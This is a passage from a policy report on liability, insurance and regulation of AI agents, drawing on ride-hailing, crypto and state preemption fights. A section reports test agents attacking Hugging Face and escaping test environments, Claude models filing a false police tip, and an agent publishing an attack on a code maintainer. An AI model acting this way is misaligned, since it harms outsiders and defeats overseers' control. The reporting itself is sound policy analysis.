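Uber challenged California's rules again in December 2016, when it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. To get a permit, a company had to show that it had $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and permit holders had to report crashes. Uber argued that it did not need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel. A week later the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no special permit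 and whose governor welcomed the company.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber settled with some of Herzberg's relatives within two weeks. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

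Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and Uber soon stopped testing in the state. In 2019 federal crash investigators put most of the blame on the operator but also faulted Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight. They recommended that the federal road-safety regulator make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. Since 2021 the regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. These reports help it find problems, but only after a crash has happened.

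More insurance would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, because Uber could already afford to compensate her family. A permit that required Uber to show how it kept operators attentive might have helped, but California's permit requirement did not apply in Arizona.

### Agents that affected outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent roughly two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither Hugging Face nor those customers had agreed to take part in the test.

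Anthropic reported in October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report the false tip.

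These incidents happened inside the companies, not while customers were using their products. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the model involved in the July attack, but OpenAI was still testing it. California alleges that, during tests, OpenAI removes safeguards that it keeps in its public models. If so, the attack is weak evidence of how often a shopping agent will harm strangers, but better evidence that a company can lose control of its agents before selling them.

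When an agent in public use causes harm, it can be hard to identify who is responsible. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library, after he rejected code it had submitted. The person who ran the agent stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh had no obvious person to sue. Responsibility is simpler to assign when the harm happens during a company's own test, because the company builds the model, sets the task and controls the equipment.

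### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on two legal grounds. In a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure conditions under constant oversight when it did not. He also relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares, for example by blocking a road or polluting a river. He argues that OpenAI's tests endanger any computer connected to the internet.

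Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped the test environment. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

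OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. The first point could help the state, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major laboratory knows about it. The second is more useful to OpenAI, since a court may see less need to order changes the company has already made.

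Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts held that they had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of a legal product. California's case against OpenAI avoids that objection because it concerns the company's own actions, not what customers did with a product it sold. But a court could still decide that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by the public.

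The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two OpenAI organisations it sued. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted every person whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, which would probably matter more. California law bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution in such a case.

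None of this would necessarily compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim for its losses. The case also differs from the suits that eight other states filed in October, which concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users, including children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Barring the defence that the AI acted by itself

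California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, stops any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from blaming harm on the AI's autonomy. Labour unions were among the law's supporters, while the technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

In the hotel example, neither the agent's maker nor the user could avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent had decided to invent the bedbugs. But the hotel would still have to prove its case, and the maker could argue that nobody could have foreseen the false reviews or that the user was mostly to blame.

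The law firm Baker Botts calls California's prohibition on this defence "narrow but targeted". It may change few outcomes, since courts have had little sympathy for the defence. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected a similar argument without a special law. The California law mainly spares victims from having to argue the point.

The main dispute will probably be whether the company could have foreseen the harm. A company that releases an agent after dozens of published incidents will find it harder to argue that it could not than one that released a similar agent two years earlier. Victims therefore have a reason to want companies to report incidents publicly, while companies have a reason not to unless the law requires it.

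### What insurers cover now

A business's existing insurance may not pay if its AI agent harms someone. General liability policies cover injuries and property damage, while professional liability policies cover costly mistakes in a service. Lucas (2026) warns in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through both, and that most businesses have not checked for them. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that by August, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI more widely.

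Many other policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputes. Explicit exclusions can cause disputes too. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that businesses already use AI for ordinary work such as writing advertisements and screening job applicants. If a customer slips on a wet floor in a shop where an agent schedules the cleaning, an insurer whose policy excludes any injury "arising out of" AI could refuse a claim that it would have paid if a manager had written the schedule.

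Some insurers are selling separate cover. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses whose AI agents act for them, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Harbor, a startup that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports. An insurer that pays for mistakes has good reason to prevent them, but it may also be tempted to relax its checks to win customers.

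These products are for businesses, so they would not help the hotel if a private individual had sent the agent. Home insurance often includes some liability cover, but usually for injuries and damaged property, not for bookings lost to a false review.

Insurers have therefore excluded AI much as they excluded driving for hire. The 2015 model bill for ride-hailing let personal insurers refuse claims because it required someone else to pay. No comparable law requires agent companies to insure the harm that ordinary policies now exclude.

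### Could governments make agent companies buy cover?

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible, so a requirement to buy it would not help victims who have no valid claim. The law readily allows claims for injuries and property damage, which are the main harms from car crashes. Agents are more likely to cause purely financial losses, for which US courts often refuse to award damages in negligence cases. Legislators would have to decide which losses victims can claim for before insurers could price them.

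Ride-hailing insurance was also difficult to price. In 2014, insurers had little data on drivers who were waiting for requests, and California regulators had to approve rates based on evidence of losses. But insurers already knew how often cars crashed and what injuries cost. An AI agent may run on a new model every few months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. A government could start with a low minimum, require companies to report losses, and set a date to review the amount. California chose its $1 million requirement for coverage against uninsured drivers without data, and legislators took 11 years to revise it, which shows why a review date matters.

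Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $5 million, and if the crashes are independent, it will almost always receive between 70 and 130. A premium of $650 per driver brings in $6.5 million, which covers the claims in nearly every year.

Now suppose the insurer covers 10,000 agents that run on the same model, with a 1% chance each year that a fault makes every one of them cause a $50,000 loss. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. In that year, the same premium would cover only 1.3% of the claims. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes because they do different tasks under different limits. Insuring agents that run on several models would spread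 the risk, but only a few companies make the most popular models.

The insurer could cap what it pays for any single fault, but victims would then bear the rest. The United States deals with a similar problem in insuring nuclear reactors. Each large reactor's operator buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. The largest AI developers could share losses in the same way. Nuclear operators cannot avoid contributing, however, because they need a licence and cannot move a reactor abroad.

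An agent company can operate from abroad, and the hotel, the user and the server may be in three different countries. Motor insurance again offers a partial model. When a foreign driver causes a crash in Europe, an office in the country where it happened can handle the claim and recover the money from the driver's insurer. Many countries also have a fund, paid for by insurers, that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. A similar fund for agents could help someone in Shambaugh's position if the law recognised the harm. But careful companies would be paying for harm caused by uninsured agents, and would object if there were many such agents.

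A government can more easily enforce an insurance requirement on companies that already need its permission or have a large local business. It could require Meta to insure Muse for up to $1 million per incident, and require the businesses that host OpenClaw to insure their customers' agents. Someone who runs OpenClaw without a hosting company could ignore the rule and would be much harder to catch than an uninsured driver.

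Testing needs a separate requirement, because a rule for consumer products would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had no customers. California already makes companies show that they can pay $5 million before they test self-driving cars on its roads. The state could require the same of AI developers before they test agents that might reach other people's computers, though $5 million could be far too little to cover an attack on a hospital or a bank.

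## How companies overturn or outlast the rules

An insurance requirement for agent companies would help only if it lasted. Uber and Lyft escaped a California law by asking voters to replace it, and an Austin rule by asking the state of Texas to override it. Crypto firms fought their regulator until a friendlier government took office. AI companies now want Congress to override state AI laws, as Texas overrode Austin's rule.

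### Proposition 22

California's ABC test could have made Uber's and Lyft's drivers employees from 2020. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies wrote an alternative law and put it to the state's voters that November. They spent more than $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as their opponents, and won almost 59% of the vote.

Proposition 22 keeps drivers as independent contractors but guarantees them some pay and benefits. Drivers must earn at least 120% of the minimum wage for the time between accepting a request and finishing the trip, plus 30 cents a mile, which rises with inflation. Drivers who average at least 15 hours a week on trips get money towards health insurance, and the companies must insure drivers against injuries at work. The measure also limits cities' power to add their own rules. Legislators need a seven-eighths majority to amend it.

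A judge ruled California's Proposition 22 unconstitutional in 2021, but an appeals court mostly reversed that decision, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. Opponents had argued that the state constitution gave power over workers' compensation to the legislature alone. The court held that voters shared that power, but it did not decide whether legislators could still extend workers' compensation to drivers.

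The appeals court had struck out a clause of Proposition 22 that made it harder for legislators to let drivers bargain collectively. In 2025 the state gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form a union while remaining contractors, as part of a deal that also cut the companies' insurance costs. Proposition 22 is still in force, though the companies have had to make some concessions.

### What drivers earned afterwards

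Estimates of drivers' pay under Proposition 22 vary widely. Uber has reported earnings of more than $30 an hour, counting only time on trips and not subtracting drivers' expenses. In 2022 the research group PolicyLink, working with a drivers' organisation that had opposed the measure, put net pay at $6.20 an hour. PolicyLink used trip records that drivers had volunteered, subtracted the cost of running a car and counted waiting time. A larger study by the University of California, Berkeley, covered about 1,100 drivers in five metropolitan areas, two of them in California. It also found that net pay before tips was well below the minimum wage.

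Most of the gap comes from which hours and costs are counted. Suppose a driver works a ten-hour shift in 2021, when the state minimum wage for large employers was $14. The driver spends six hours on trips and drives 160 miles, 100 of them on trips. Proposition 22 guarantees $130.80 for the shift.

| How to calculate hourly pay | Result |
|---|---|
| Count only the six hours on trips and ignore car costs | $21.80 |
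| Count all ten hours and subtract 30 cents a mile | $8.28 |
| Count all ten hours and subtract 56 cents a mile, the US tax authority's rate for 2021 | $4.12 |

Waiting time should be counted if the driver could not do anything else with it, though a driver who uses two apps at once may count the same hour twice. The right figure for car costs is less clear, because the tax rate includes insurance and depreciation, and a driver who already owned the car would pay some of those costs anyway.

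None of these estimates shows by itself how Proposition 22 changed pay, because that depends on what the companies would have done if required to employ their drivers. New York's experience suggests that they would have let fewer people drive. Drivers also may not be receiving everything the measure promised. The news organisation CalMatters reported in 2024 that no state agency was taking responsibility for enforcing it.

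### Austin's driver checks

In December 2015 Austin's city council voted to require fingerprint-based criminal background checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft backed a petition that forced a public vote on replacing the rules, and spent more than $8 million on the campaign, a record for the city. They lost in May 2016 and stopped operating there two days later.

Smaller services, including the non-profit RideAustin, accepted the checks, took over some of the business and kept ride-hailing available in Austin. In a survey of people who had used Uber or Lyft there, 42% said they had switched to another ride-hailing app for the kind of trip they last took, and 41% had gone back to driving themselves.

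A year later, the Texas legislature used its power of preemption to override the city. The new law cancelled local ride-hailing rules, created a state licence and required background checks but not fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned as soon as the governor signed it, and the local services soon lost much of their business. Although the companies had failed to persuade Austin's voters, they needed only the support of state legislators, most of whom were elected elsewhere.

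### How crypto firms got a friendlier regulator

The US securities regulator, the SEC, sued the crypto exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023, arguing that they were trading unregistered securities. A judge let most of the Coinbase case proceed in March 2024. Meanwhile, the industry raised money for Fairshake, a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections.

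Donald Trump took office in January 2025. He had courted the crypto industry, and his family had its own crypto business. The SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase in February and Binance in May. It said it dropped the Coinbase case because of its plans to reform crypto regulation, not because of any view of the merits. In July Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which created a legal category for issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value. Issuers must back their tokens fully with safe assets and publish what they hold.

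No one can separate the effect of the industry's money from that of a president who already favoured the industry. The money had much less effect in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a critic it had helped to defeat in 2024, from returning to the Senate, but he won.

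Even so, the industry will keep much of what it gained. The SEC could later take a harder line on new conduct, but it cannot refile the Coinbase case because it agreed to dismiss it permanently. Repealing the GENIUS Act would take another act of Congress. The banks' gain from the delay to section 1033, the US rule on access to bank data, is less secure because a future regulator could revive much of what the current one is reconsidering.

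### Rules that held

New York City's registration law for short-term rentals remains in force despite Airbnb's repeated requests to change it. The hotel industry and tenants' groups had strong reasons to defend the law. Unlike Uber in Texas, Airbnb also had no friendlier state government to turn to, because New York State already banned many of the same rentals.

In Massachusetts, app companies proposed a version of Proposition 22 for the 2022 election. The state's highest court kept it off the ballot because the state constitution bars measures that combine unrelated subjects, so the existing employment law stayed in place. Besides defining drivers' employment status, the proposal appeared to limit the companies' liability to people whom drivers injured. The state's attorney general was already suing Uber and Lyft over drivers' status. In 2024 the two companies settled the suit for $175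 million and guaranteed drivers $32.50 for each hour on trips, but the drivers remained contractors.

Minneapolis kept part of the driver pay rule it wanted. In 2024 the city set minimum pay at $1.40 a mile plus 51 cents a minute, and Uber and Lyft threatened to leave. Minnesota then overrode the city with a statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile plus 31 cents a minute. This reduced the guarantee for a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip from $25.80 to $18.90 but extended it to drivers across the state. By contrast, Texas had removed Austin's fingerprint requirement without an equivalent replacement.

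### What AI companies spend on politics

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

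The two networks spent most heavily against each other. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost.

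Lobbying continues between elections and attracts less attention. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Meta with 55 and Amazon with 48. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring.

These figures cover far more than agents. Tanglis and O'Grady included anyone whose filings mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once, so a hospital group's lobbyist could count as much as one working for OpenAI. Meta and Amazon also disagree about agents. Meta's own interests are mixed because Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would probably open both Amazon and Facebook to outside agents.

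Lobbying about agents is easier to identify in disputes over particular rules, such as TechNet's opposition to California's law barring defendants from blaming harm on an AI's autonomy. Such efforts are small compared with the campaign for a national AI law, but that law could decide which state rules on agents remain in force.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Congress has so far refused to override these state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). That November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill to override state laws instead (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption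 of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

The White House then tried other methods. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. Neither an executive order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law, but a court could strike down the law or the state could give in.

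Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court ruled on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the act in court. In May 2026 the governor signed a new law based mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the state had already delayed the original law after criticism from businesses.

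In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to pass a national law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. A bipartisan draft in June included three years of preemption of state law (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn existing state protections into a federal ceiling, Roll Call (2026) reported. The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It was still in committee in September, and none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

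*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November. Trahan, a Democrat, now wants the bill to set minimum protections and let states keep stronger ones. As of early December 2026, states can still write their own rules for agents.

### What an override would mean for agents

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave most rules on shopping agents alone. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. States could still regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it, and enforce their general consumer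 and liability laws.

The White House proposal would go further. Biometric Update reports that it would stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI or penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct. It would also override state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Its effect on agents would depend on the final wording, but some hypothetical state rules show the difference:

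| State rule | FRONTIER Act as introduced | White House proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent must ask before spending more than $200 | Probably survives as a rule on deployment | Open to challenge as an undue burden |
| An agent's maker must refund purchases that break the user's limits | Probably survives | Could fall as a rule on developer liability |
| A developer must report incidents that could cause mass casualties | Overridden | Probably overridden |

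Much would depend on who counts as a developer. Meta both builds AI models and runs Muse, so it could argue that a spending rule for Muse is a rule on AI development. Congress could rule out this argument by stating that a company that does both must follow state rules for deployers whenever it offers an agent to the public.

### Is AI less popular than Uber was?

Bradley Tusk, now a startup investor, ran Uber's early political campaigns, which relied on politicians' fear of annoying Uber's customers. In Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, he argues that politicians respond to whatever affects their next election, and that voters have turned against AI. He expects stricter regulation and thinks donations and attack ads will not be nearly enough to stop it. On this view, AI companies lack the public support that was Uber's main political asset.

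The polling supports him on AI in general. In a March 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey that he cites, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 42% expected a negative one. Stan reports that in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Those votes are better evidence than the super PACs' defeats, because the election went badly for Republicans in general, and most of those whom either network supported lost.

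Recent legislation supports Tusk's view less clearly. He lists new laws on data centres, chatbots and AI in health care, passed by both Republican-led and Democratic-led states, and MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also describes how state bills have continued to grow in number. But Colorado weakened its AI law during the same period, and Congress has passed no general AI law.

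Hostility to AI may also matter less for agents than for data centres, because a data centre has neighbours who can vote against it, while few people except the companies involved care about a rule on how an agent confirms a payment. Muse became popular in the same year as these polls, so some people who dislike AI may still object to losing a useful agent. Even a vote against the companies may not stop them, since voters in Austin sided against Uber and Lyft and the companies still got their way.

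Tusk advises companies to propose regulations that their own product meets, and ideally only theirs. Tesla's dealership law in New Jersey worked this way. A large agent company could do the same by supporting a licence that requires expensive tests it has already passed. The licence would look like tougher regulation while keeping out smaller rivals. Public hostility would make such a proposal easier to pass.

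### When one national rule makes sense

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The argument for uniform rules is strong for technical standards. An agent in Ohio may buy from a shop in Texas through a server in Virginia, so it would be wasteful for each state to require a different digital signature or record of the user's instructions. Europe's competing standards for bank access caused similar waste.

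Requiring separate approval in each state can also exclude smaller companies and their customers. State-by-state registration kept many people from lending through Prosper or LendingClub. A national licence for agents that make payments would avoid that problem, as would an agreement between states to recognise one another's licences.

Companies also complain, reasonably, that federal decisions are unpredictable. In June 2026, the government issued its order against two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to about 20 approved partners. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives, including some whose companies had supported deregulation, then wanted a formal process. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would help companies plan and let outsiders see why the government had approved or blocked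 a model.

The case for overriding state rules is much weaker for refunds and liability. Companies already sell across states with different consumer laws, and a state can try a refund rule for agents before Congress knows which version works. If such rules were overridden without a federal replacement, the user with the $640 ticket to Denver would be no better protected than before.

Trahan's floor would avoid that result but would not give companies a single rule, and someone would have to decide which protections are stronger. If federal law capped each agent purchase at $200 and a state instead required the user to approve every payment, the state's rule would prevent more small mistakes, but it would allow a $640 mistake if the user approved the payment without reading it.
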